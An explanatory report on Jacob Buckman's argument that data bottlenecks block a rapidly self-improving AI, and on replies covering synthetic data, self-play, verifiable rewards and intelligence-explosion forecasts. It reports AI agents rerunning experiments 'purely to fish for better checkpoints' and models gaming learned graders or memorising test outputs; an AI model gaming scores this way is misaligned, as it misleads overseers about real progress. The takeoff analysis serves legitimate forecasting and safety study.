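# Jacob Buckman's "We Aren't Close To Creating A Rapidly Self-Improving AI" and the replies to it

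## What Buckman argued, and the scenario he argued against

In April 2023 the machine learning researcher Jacob Buckman published an essay arguing that the current way of building AI will not lead to an overnight explosion into superintelligence. He had already pointed to data as the obstacle in 2022, because AI systems learn from examples, people have to supply many of those examples, and faster computers do not speed up that work.

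*We Aren't Close To Creating A Rapidly Self-Improving AI* appeared on 26 April 2023 in Buckman's newsletter, *As Clay Awakens*, and drew 29 comments. Five weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had released an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Neither the full text of the essay nor any thread about it on the forum LessWrong was accessible, so this section describes the argument only in general terms. Buckman's reasoning is taken from a companion essay of September 2022. The other writers address the same question but are not replying to him.

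Buckman has mostly researched how programs learn. During his doctoral work at McGill University and the Montreal institute Mila, he studied learning from fixed datasets, where a program must work out good actions from a record of past ones without trying anything new. He then co-founded Manifest AI, a laboratory that, according to Deep Tech Week's biography *Jacob Buckman*, develops models that can take in very large amounts of material at once, known as long-context learning. He discussed the same subject in a 2025 TWIML AI interview, *Recurrence and Attention for Long-Context Transformers with Jacob Buckman*.

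### How a model learns from data

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer feeds the function a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make that prediction slightly better. The model learns arithmetic and French grammar from these examples rather than from rules written by hand, so it will probably lack anything the examples lack.

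Buckman (2022), in *Recursively Self-Improving AI Is Already Here*, compared machine learning with ordinary programming. A compiler turns a programmer's code into a program that runs. In machine learning, the training procedure plays the same role, but it uses both code, which specifies the network's design, and a dataset, which determines the weights. Improving either one can produce a better program. An AI could therefore improve itself without changing its own code, by adding examples to its training data.

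### The self-improvement loop

The scenario goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people do, and its successor would design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Buckman opened the 2023 essay with the popular version, in which an AI that learns how to improve its own intelligence might bootstrap itself to "a god-like intellect" (the opening lines survive in *As Clay Awakens*, Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter).

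Scientific American describes Good's idea as a system that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a broader loop involving AI agents, human researchers, automatic evaluations and computing hardware, provided that each cycle's output adds to the capacity for the next. This section uses "recursive self-improvement" in the broader sense, in which an AI improves AI systems and the improved systems make the next improvements. An AI that does a growing share of a laboratory's work does not necessarily meet this definition, because its work may not make the next round more productive.

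Even a real feedback loop does not have to produce explosive growth. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* tells a parable about a company that spends its profits on research, which raises its profits further, until it manufactures everything on Earth. Many real companies reinvest their profits in research, but none has taken over all manufacturing.

The cases differ in how an AI's capability, y, grows over time. If a fixed team of people improves the AI at a steady rate m, then dy/dt = m, and capability grows linearly. If the AI improves itself at a rate proportional to its own capability, then dy/dt = m·y, and capability grows exponentially, like compound interest. More generally, dy/dt = m·y^p. When p is between 0 and 1, each gain speeds up the next, but growth is slower than exponential. When p is above 1, y reaches infinity in a finite time. No physical process can do this, but it is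 roughly what people have in mind when they speak of an explosion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that a process feeding back into itself should either fizzle out or run away. He thought it unlikely that diminishing returns would be balanced precisely enough to produce something gentler in between. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the two best-known philosophical defences of the scenario, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, and argues that the growth assumptions in both are undersupported. In the notation above, this dispute is largely about p.

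Two of the conditions for an explosion listed in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, are that the loop must be closed, so that models can keep improving and producing further models, and that it must amplify itself, so that each model brings larger improvements than the last. Thorstad's doubts concern the second condition. An objection from data concerns the first, because if people have to put something into every cycle, the loop is not closed, and p hardly matters.

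### What counts as a fast takeoff

In this report, a fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within about a year or less. Some writers mean something much quicker. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a rise over days or even hours in its textbook, and asks readers to imagine the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 happening every day. The speed matters because in a slow takeoff, people who find that a safety method fails can fix it before the systems become much more powerful, and governments and companies have time to coordinate.

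Gradual change can still be fast, though. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to Mount Everest, where the height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next but the slopes are still steep. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within one more year. People had been calling that kind of forecast a slow takeoff, but its last stage is fast by the one-year definition.

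The subtitle of Buckman's 2023 essay rules out an "overnight" explosion under the "current paradigm". An argument can succeed against an overnight rise without ruling out a rise over twelve months, so it matters which version Buckman was denying.

### The argument from data

Buckman begins the 2022 essay by granting that recursive self-improvement already exists. Researchers call it active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. He asks readers to imagine opening GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and finding that it has a question for them. If Jane had eight apples and Charlie ate half of them, how many does Jane have now? The user types "four". OpenAI adds the answer to its training data along with thousands of others like it and retrains the model overnight. By the next day GPT-3 can do sums about apples. It has improved itself, and the improved model can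 choose the next question.

Buckman gave two explanations for why years of research on such methods had not produced a superintelligence. One is that the active learning algorithms of the time were bad. The other is that feedback on most real problems comes from outside the computer, such as from a person typing an answer, a robot moving its arm, or an artist drawing a picture, and faster chips don't speed up the person.

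The arithmetic is the same as for any process with one slow step. Suppose that a round of improvement takes ten days of computing and ten days of collecting answers. Make the computing a thousand times faster, and the round shrinks from twenty days to slightly more than ten. A thousandfold gain in speed has bought a twofold gain in progress, and no further gain in computing will buy much more. In terms of the equations above, the AI's growing capability stops setting the rate of improvement, and the supply of answers sets it instead. (This limits the number of rounds in a year. It puts no limit on how much a model gains in each round, and a company can hire more people to answer questions in parallel.)

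In its general form, then, the argument has four steps:

1. With enough good data for a task, present methods can bring a model up to the level of the best humans at that task.
2. People construct that data. They decide which examples or tasks a model should learn from, and they obtain the correct answers or grades.
3. No good automatic method exists for doing this, because nobody understands well enough which data points matter for learning.
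4. AI therefore improves only about as fast as people can do this work, and a rapid ascent would need a breakthrough in dataset construction first.

Versions of the last three steps appear in the 2022 essay. The first step does not, but it fits what Buckman wrote elsewhere. In a May 2023 post that Reletter also lists, he called deep learning algorithms "the best model we have for intelligence". His objection is about who will supply the data. He accepts nearly everything else claimed for neural networks, and does not make the familiar complaint that they cannot really think or will soon stop improving.

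"Enough good data" can mean several things. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* credits Herbie Bradley with dividing data needs into quantity, quality and coverage. A developer may need more data of a kind it already has. It may need better data, such as expert solutions to hard mathematics problems in place of mediocre ones. Or it may need data on knowledge and skills that the dataset lacks, such as operating factory machines. Filtering can raise quality, but it won't teach a model to run a lathe if nothing in the dataset concerns lathes.

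Companies still pay people to do a good deal of this work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, after a steep rise over two years. But it also reports guesses that generating data takes about 20% of the companies' computing, so machines already have a large part in the work. The claim that people construct the data was much more accurate in 2022 than it is now.

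*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, reports a theoretical argument by the computer scientist Hector Zenil that a language model training on its own output cannot improve without bound unless it receives a continuing stream of signal from outside or gains the ability, which current systems lack, to build symbolic models. This supports Buckman's instinct that a learner cannot keep improving indefinitely from its own output alone. It is weaker than the argument from data, because the outside signal does not have to come from a person.

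### Choosing the right examples

There is decent evidence for the claim that nobody knows which data points matter. Developers commonly filter training text for passages that look good to a human reader. But Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) found that choosing text for its similarity to "high quality" sources may do no better than choosing at random, and can do worse. If experts are that unreliable at recognizing good examples, an AI that only copied their judgement would be unreliable too.

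A solution would take the tasks a model should do well at, a training procedure and a pool of candidate examples, and find the subset that yields the best model. There are too many subsets to search directly. A pool of only 100 examples has 2^100 of them, about 1.3 × 10^30, and the direct way to test each one is to train a model on it. Engstrom and colleagues avoid the search by modelling how the training procedure responds to data and using that model to select examples. So by 2024 people had begun to automate the choice, but this method picks from an existing pool and leaves open where the pool comes from.

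The two explanations Buckman's 2022 essay gives for slow self-improvement also have different implications. If the algorithms for choosing data are bad, one good idea could remove the obstacle, perhaps suddenly. If the obstacle is the time it takes to get feedback from the real world, better algorithms help only by reducing how much feedback is needed. Buckman relied on both explanations. He allowed that active learning could become much more efficient, but thought that any learner must see some minimum amount of data before it can reach a particular correct conclusion.

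Buckman is right that learning requires a minimum amount of data, but that minimum can be tiny. A learner needs at least 20 yes-or-no answers to single out one explanation among a million, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million, and 20 are enough if it can choose questions that halve the possibilities each time. Real problems are seldom so neat. Still, present systems may use far more data than the minimum, so we can infer little from it about how fast learning could go.

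### How much the argument claims

Buckman's title says "aren't close" rather than "never", and the subtitle limits the claim to the current paradigm. In the 2022 essay, Buckman went further in one respect, claiming that gathering data will always require interaction with the real world and will always be slow compared with computing. That claim is much harder to defend. But Buckman wrote of "most" real-world problems, which leaves room for tasks where a computer can produce the feedback itself, as when a program learns Go by playing against itself.

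The usual argument from data also leaves out a premise it needs. In Buckman's comparison with a compiler, a model can be improved through its code or its dataset, and a shortage of data blocks only the second route. An AI that found a better training procedure could get more out of the same examples. The argument therefore rules out a rapid rise only if better code cannot make up for scarce data, or if finding better code is itself slow. It also depends on the people doing the data work staying hard to replace, which is harder to defend if AI reaches human level at that work too.

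A limit on how fast AI can improve itself does not make it safe. A system that takes ten years to become dangerous still becomes dangerous, and people can do harm with a model that never improves itself. Someone could therefore accept everything Buckman argued about data and still be worried about AI. Buckman himself concluded in 2022 that recursive self-improvement is "nothing to fear" on its own, because he thought slow self-improvement was not dangerous. He took up the wider question separately, in a post of 22 May 2023 called *I'm Not Worried About An AI Apocalypse*.

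## Can an AI make its own training data?

An AI can already make much of its own training data in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. This contradicts the third step of Buckman's argument, that no good automatic method exists for building datasets. That step is much more plausible for work that no program can grade, such as writing a novel.

Constructing a dataset means producing examples, making sure their answers are right, and working out which ones will teach the model something new. Overnight, GPT-3 could easily have produced a million questions like the apple sums in Buckman's 2022 essay. Many of its answers would have been wrong, which is why Buckman's imaginary user had to type "four". Once a model can halve eight apples, a question about halving ten will probably teach it very little, even with a correct answer.

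### Training on a model's own text

A model can easily produce training examples. Developers call these synthetic data, as opposed to data collected from people or the world. Fortune (2025) explains that synthetic data is attractive because a model can write realistic examples of situations that are rare in existing datasets. But the same article mentions research in which models got worse after a few rounds of training on such data.

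The best-known experiment of that kind is in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a language model, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The later models made more errors, and the rarer parts of the original data disappeared first. The researchers called this model collapse.

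Chance alone can make a topic disappear when each model trains only on the previous model's writing. Suppose one sentence in a thousand is about lathes, and each model trains on 1,000 sentences. The probability that the first batch has no sentence about lathes is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model never learns about lathes and can't write about them, so no later model learns about them either.

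Model collapse depends heavily on whether the developer discards the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each round's synthetic text to it, and their models did not collapse. In a simple statistical version of the problem, replacing the data each round makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Accumulating the data keeps the error below about 1.64 times its first-round level, however many rounds follow.

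That removes a reason to expect disaster, but to improve, a model also needs some way to separate its good outputs from its bad ones. *Recursive Improvement* (Kellogg, 2025) describes a method that needs no outside help: the model writes questions, answers each one many times, and trains on the answers that win a majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is independently right 60% of the time. A majority of 15 attempts is then right about 79% of the time, so the vote yields better data than the model's usual output. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 21% of the time, and training on it reinforces the mistake. Voting can make a model more consistent, but it can't correct an error that the model usually makes.

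### Where the right answers come from

Go has a better source of answers, because its rules determine who won. In 2017 the company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any human games. It produced its own training data by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play.

AlphaZero starts with a neural network whose weights are random. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to search possible continuations. The search produces new move probabilities, which are usually better than the network's because the search looks ahead. The program plays both sides until the game ends, then labels each position with the search's probabilities and the final result. Training adjusts the network to predict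 both. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which produces better labels for further training.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. At around 200 moves a game, that produced roughly a billion labelled positions without any human labelling. More computing power produces more games, so the feedback speeds up along with everything else. Buckman thought this would not happen for most real-world problems.

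Go is well suited to generating training data, though. Turing Post calls it a closed world, with fixed rules, a clean reward and nothing hidden from the players. The program can simulate any move perfectly, and the result is never in dispute. Nobody has equally exact rules for predicting what happens when a company changes its prices.

Mathematics and programming are closer to Go than most other work, because a program can compare a numerical answer with the known one or run code against tests. Developers use these automatic checks to produce training signals, called verifiable rewards. The best-known early model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

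To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek began with a base model, one trained only to predict text. Developers would normally then train such a model to imitate worked solutions, but DeepSeek skipped that stage. The model attempted problems, and simple rules scored its answers for correctness and format, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains.

The training method compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt is 0.75 above the average and a wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

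R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students, rose from about 16% to above 70%. It learned to reason towards the answers without any human reasoning to copy in this stage. But its explanations were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek collected thousands of examples in a more natural conversational style before training the finished model, R1.

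People also helped create the problems. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that someone still has to construct the exact answers or the tests, unless a stronger model does it. R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can do without human solutions, but not that it can do without human questions.

### Which examples teach something new

Choosing good questions can save a lot of work. For example, a dial might run from 0 to 1, with an alarm that sounds whenever the dial is above some unknown setting. The task is to narrow that setting down to an interval of 0.001. Each test gives one label, alarm or silence.

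With n tests at random settings, the average gap between neighbouring tests is about 1/n. The gap that contains the threshold is about twice as wide on average, because a wide gap is more likely to contain it. Narrowing that gap to 0.001 therefore takes about 2,000 tests. A learner that chooses its own tests can start at 0.5, discard the half that can't contain the threshold, and keep testing the middle of what remains. After 10 tests, the remaining interval is 2^-10 wide, or about 0.00098.

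Active learning works so well here because the learner knows what form the answer takes. There is a single threshold, so silence at 0.5 rules out everything below 0.5. If the alarm instead sounded only inside a band 0.001 wide, somewhere on the dial, silence at 0.5 would rule out almost nothing, and finding the band could take about 1,000 tests, however cleverly the learner chose them.

This difficulty is much worse for large neural networks. Nobody knows how to list everything a network with billions of weights might learn and then pick the question that eliminates half of it. What an example teaches also depends on all the other examples in the dataset. A common substitute is to ask for labels where the model's predictions are least certain. But its prediction of a coin toss should be uncertain, and labelling a million tosses won't help it predict the next one. A model can also give a wrong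 answer with high confidence, and this rule then skips the questions that would correct it.

Self-play in Go avoids much of this problem but does not solve it in general. Each player faces a copy of itself, so the opponent is never much too weak or too strong. Mathematics has no opponent to set the difficulty, so the problems have to be chosen some other way.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a language model set problems for itself. The same model writes a programming task as the "proposer" and tries to complete it as the "solver". A Python interpreter, the software that runs Python code, works out the correct answer. Microsoft Research had presented the general idea at a 2023 conference, in the form of a self-play pipeline for improving a language model.

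For example, a program might double a number and add 3, so the input 5 gives the output 13. The model might have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces 13, or write a program that fits a set of inputs and outputs. Python can check any of these answers in a fraction of a second.

The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that the reward is zero when every attempt fails. A task that the solver completes in one of eight attempts earns 7/8, and one that it completes in seven earns 1/8. The proposer therefore learns to write tasks that are hard for the current model but still possible. As the model improves, old tasks become easier and their reward falls.

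This is an automatic but crude way to choose which examples to learn from. The formula can't distinguish a long, tedious calculation from an equally difficult problem that teaches a useful technique. Even so, training on self-made programming tasks also improved performance in mathematics, raising the average scores of two models, each with 7 billion weights, by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Other models that had trained on programming problems chosen by experts gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

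Zhao and colleagues also compared their system with earlier ones trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems without worked solutions. Theirs scored 1.8 points higher on average across mathematics and programming. The lead is small, but even a tie would have been a problem for Buckman's third step, because their system used none of those problems. The gains also grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

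"Zero data" is an exaggeration, however, because the models had learned from an enormous amount of text before the experiment began. The researchers also chose the three types of task, the reward formula and the programming language.

### New abilities or old ones

That earlier learning matters because practice may only bring out what a model can already do. Several of the same researchers tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, giving each model many attempts at every problem.

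Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of success on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts, so a low score on the first attempt can hide an ability that the model rarely uses.

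The trained models did better on one attempt, as expected, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

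So the training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all. If every such method had this effect, training on data it made itself could never take a model far beyond what it had learned from human text, and a new form of Buckman's argument would still hold. Yue and colleagues found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions did add new abilities, but this can't help the strongest model in the world, because there is no stronger model to copy.

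There are good reasons to doubt that this ceiling is fixed. Greater reliability can produce new abilities when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 50-step argument without an error about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The experiments also used fairly small models, and the researchers blamed current training methods. They suggested longer training and more interaction with an environment as possible remedies. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the opposite claim for curriculum training, which arranges the tasks in a planned order.

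A mathematical result from late 2026 also makes a low ceiling hard to believe in. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library certified it on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude can't have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

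The proof doesn't show how Anthropic made the data that Claude learned from, so it is not direct evidence that an AI constructed its own dataset. Google DeepMind has described more of the training behind AlphaProof, an earlier program that also writes its proofs in Lean and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof practised on millions of Lean statements, which another model had translated from problems that people wrote. The Riemann proof shows how far an AI can get beyond existing human answers when a computer can check the work. Lean can determine whether a proof is correct, but not which theorem is worth proving, and people chose the target. People also chose the problems behind the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October, which were written by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly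 with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

### Work that no program can grade

Most work has nothing like Lean to check it. A developer can have another model grade an essay or a business plan, which produces a score without a person. *It's not that hard to build recursively self-improving AI*, a LessWrong post, applies the idea to fiction, with one role writing stories and another criticising them. A commenter argues that this should work better when the critic has independent standards. If the writer and the critic share the same bad taste, more practice will not improve the stories.

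DeepSeek used a learned grader too. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the last stage of R1's training covered general use as well as reasoning, and added rewards from neural networks that predict which answers people prefer. Such a grader can use a limited number of human judgements to score any number of answers. But if it slightly overrates long answers, the model will learn to write longer ones and its scores will rise. Someone would have to ask readers again to find out that the answers had become worse.

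Even automatic checks can fail this way. If a programming task has only three tests, a model can pass by storing the three expected outputs without solving the problem. Research is also hard to grade. *The low-hanging fruit of AI self-improvement* distinguishes simple optimisation from original research ideas, which take substantial resources to verify.

Buckman's third step, then, mostly fails for checkable tasks. Models can produce the examples, programs can grade them, and the solver's success rate is a rough but useful guide to which ones are worth keeping. People still build the checkers and often choose the problems. But one good checker can grade millions of examples, while labelling by hand takes human work for each one, so human work limits the number of different skills a model can practise much more than the amount of practice it gets.

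For tasks without such a check, most of this step of the argument still holds. AI graders reduce how many human judgements a developer needs, but the developer still needs some and has no general method for telling which would help most. Some tasks also have an objective answer that takes a long time to arrive. A forecast of tomorrow's rain needs no human grader, but it can't be checked until tomorrow, and a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks can take years.

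## Would a shortage of data prevent a fast takeoff?

A shortage of data would probably slow a takeoff, but it would rule out a fast one only if data work took up most of the time or the shortage got worse as AI improved. Data also doesn't seem to be the most immediate obstacle to automating AI research in 2026. AI agents can already do most of the engineering, but they are much worse at judging which experiments are worth running and what the results show.

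### How much one slow step matters

Suppose data work takes 20 days of a 100-day development cycle and nobody can speed it up, while AI makes everything else 100 times faster. The other 80 days shrink to 0.8, so the cycle takes 20.8 days and runs 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't make it more than 5 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Nathan Lambert uses it in *Lossy self-improvement* to argue against a fast takeoff.

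But a fivefold speed-up would fit five years of progress into one, which might well be enough for a fast takeoff. If data work took half of the cycle, as in the earlier example, the same progress would take at least two and a half years. The 20% figure is only an illustration. Transformer reports a similar figure for data generation, but that is a guess about computing, not about how long anyone spends waiting for data.

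After the speed-up, data work takes up 96% of the shorter cycle, so a company would have a strong reason to point its AI at that work. Making data work ten times faster would cut the cycle to 2.8 days, about 36 times faster than the original. Amdahl's law is therefore a strong objection only if data work stays slow.

### Could AI take over the data work?

The most direct objection to Buckman's argument is that its first step seems to undermine its fourth. The first step is that present methods can bring a model up to the level of the best humans at any task, given enough good data. The fourth is that AI improves only about as fast as people can do the data work. But constructing datasets is itself a task, so the first step should apply to it too. A model that could do it would work faster than a person, and a company could run thousands of copies. When a model masters a benchmark, human researchers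 write a harder one, and an AI as good as those researchers could presumably do the same.

The best answer is that learning to build datasets also requires "enough good data." A model would need examples of good dataset construction, and even experts often can't tell which data will help. But an AI that chose data only as well as the experts do, and did it 100 times faster, would still speed up the work. It could also learn from results instead of examples, by training a small model on each candidate dataset and keeping the dataset that worked best. This is expensive, but it requires computer time rather than human labor.

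AI research is also an unusually convenient subject to create data for. Forethought points out that an AI company can watch its own models fail at research, work out what they are missing, and write new tests or demonstrations. The company doesn't need anyone else's permission or data to do this.

The objection therefore works well if the shortage is of human labour, but less well if it is of feedback from the world, because a thousand copies of an AI can't make a five-year drug trial finish sooner.

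The human labour is still scarce. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI companies. Some of these environments teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions. McIntyre told Transformer that building them takes expert attackers, and that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire."

### Learning more from less data

Better algorithms could also reduce the amount of data AI needs. People are far more sample-efficient than present AI, meaning that they learn more from the same amount of data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice. Much better learning algorithms are therefore possible, at least in brains.

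Forethought expects AI to find such an algorithm during a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-made improvements in software accelerate AI progress without more computing hardware. It describes three phases, in which AI first catches up with people at AI research, then improves itself quickly inside a data centre, and finally learns the thousands of other jobs in the economy.

A shortage of data could significantly delay the first phase. Developers have plenty of programming data but much less that demonstrates good research judgement. If training on one task continues to help only a little with others, developers may need to create data for most parts of a researcher's job.

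Forethought expects two problems in the second phase. One is that AI will invent methods no human has written about. Current models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. No such material would exist for a new design invented by AI, so the AI might be worse at using it than at using the Transformer. The AI could write its own tutorials, but that would take time and computing power.

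The other problem is that people can't provide better examples once AI surpasses them. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. An AI that already outperforms bankers would have to produce better demonstrations itself, for example by thinking about each one for much longer.

Forethought concludes that these problems would slow the explosion without stopping it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. For example, if the first step of progress takes 12 months and each later step takes half as long as the one before, all the steps together take 24 months. If every step takes 50% longer, the total is 36 months, but each step still takes half as long as the one before. In the equation dy/dt = m·y^p, the shortage lowers m but does not change p.

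This depends on the handicap staying the same at every step. If it doubled each time, it would cancel the halving, every step would take 12 months, and progress would never accelerate. Forethought argues that the handicap should stay about the same because every new method starts without a library of human writing. That is plausible for written explanations but less convincing for physical experiments, which could easily get longer as the questions get harder.

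A shortage of computing power may be a bigger threat to the explosion than a shortage of data. Some new algorithms only show their advantage in larger training runs, and by definition the explosion has to happen without much more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether the returns to software research, r, are above or below one. These returns are roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, and its output is proportional to its capability, then p = 2 − 1/r. Forethought thinks a fixed supply of computing power could plausibly halve r. Halving it from 1.5 to 0.75 would lower p from 1.33 to 0.67, turning an explosion into growth slower than exponential.

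### When the data does not exist

Tom Reed's central argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) is that sample efficiency doesn't help if there is nothing to learn from. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research, but doubts that this would quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything else.

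Reed thinks programming is a special case because the code that programmers write is the work itself, and GitHub, a website where they share it, holds an enormous amount. For most jobs, the internet has only descriptions of the work and advice about it. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He writes, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a later round of investment in a start-up).

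Reed doesn't think simulation can supply the missing data. An AI in a data centre would have to judge its progress by tests, and tests can mislead. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. Some information also doesn't exist until someone acts. Nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for a new product until a company offers it to them, so a simulator can't provide that information. Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most work by doing it, as companies deploy AI throughout the economy.

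Forethought has a good reply, which is that a learning algorithm can work in domains other than the ones it was developed on. The AlphaZero algorithm can learn either chess or Go, even though a network that has learned chess can't play Go. Researchers could develop an algorithm on programming and mathematics, then test how quickly it learns accounting software, a computer game or a government IT system. If it does well on all of these, it will probably do well in a warehouse too. Reed doubts that researchers could recognize the best learning algorithm without a realistic set of problems to try it on, but digital problems are already very varied.

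The AI would still have to collect data about the warehouse. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could wear cameras and record their screens, producing over 300 years of experience in four months. Reed told Transformer that training could begin only after months of recording the staff of the chipmaker TSMC, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. He expects such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years. Companies may also refuse to share the knowledge that makes them profitable. Forethought replies that an AI company could pay them well, or train a model that only they can use.

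Recordings show what people did, but not what would have happened if they had acted differently. That matters little for stacking shelves but a lot for running a company, where the results of a decision may take years to appear. Forethought's guess that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion therefore seems too confident for jobs like that.

### What happens when AI does AI research

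Several groups directly tested AI agents' ability to do research in 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of a different unpublished paper. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data differs from the data a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results.

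The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small dataset, gave up too early and moved on to something weaker. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Part of the problem was the agents' choice of data. They could search the web and run large experiments, but they chose small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets that couldn't answer the question. This supports Buckman's third step, since choosing good data was one of the things the agents couldn't do. The sample is only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them, although a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

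*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI with a clearer measure of success. The agents had to invent a training method as good as a recently published human method, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen that method's paper, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

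Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that probably knew the published method still failed to match it. Owen and Bye therefore blame poor execution as well as a lack of ideas. They don't identify a shortage of data as the cause, but it could still be an indirect one, because models are trained on many finished papers but few records of how researchers decided to abandon bad ideas.

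Models released since then are better, but still limited. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2 December 2026) presented 45 research tasks, including choosing training data. An agent's score is how much of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect result it closes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 29.7%, and no model averaged above 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text. A perfect result may be impossible (nobody can predict every next word in a text, for example), so a score of 29.7% doesn't mean that the AI is 29.7% as good as a person.

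Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of code changes went through with little human involvement. The obstacle in these figures is the need for human steering rather than a shortage of data.

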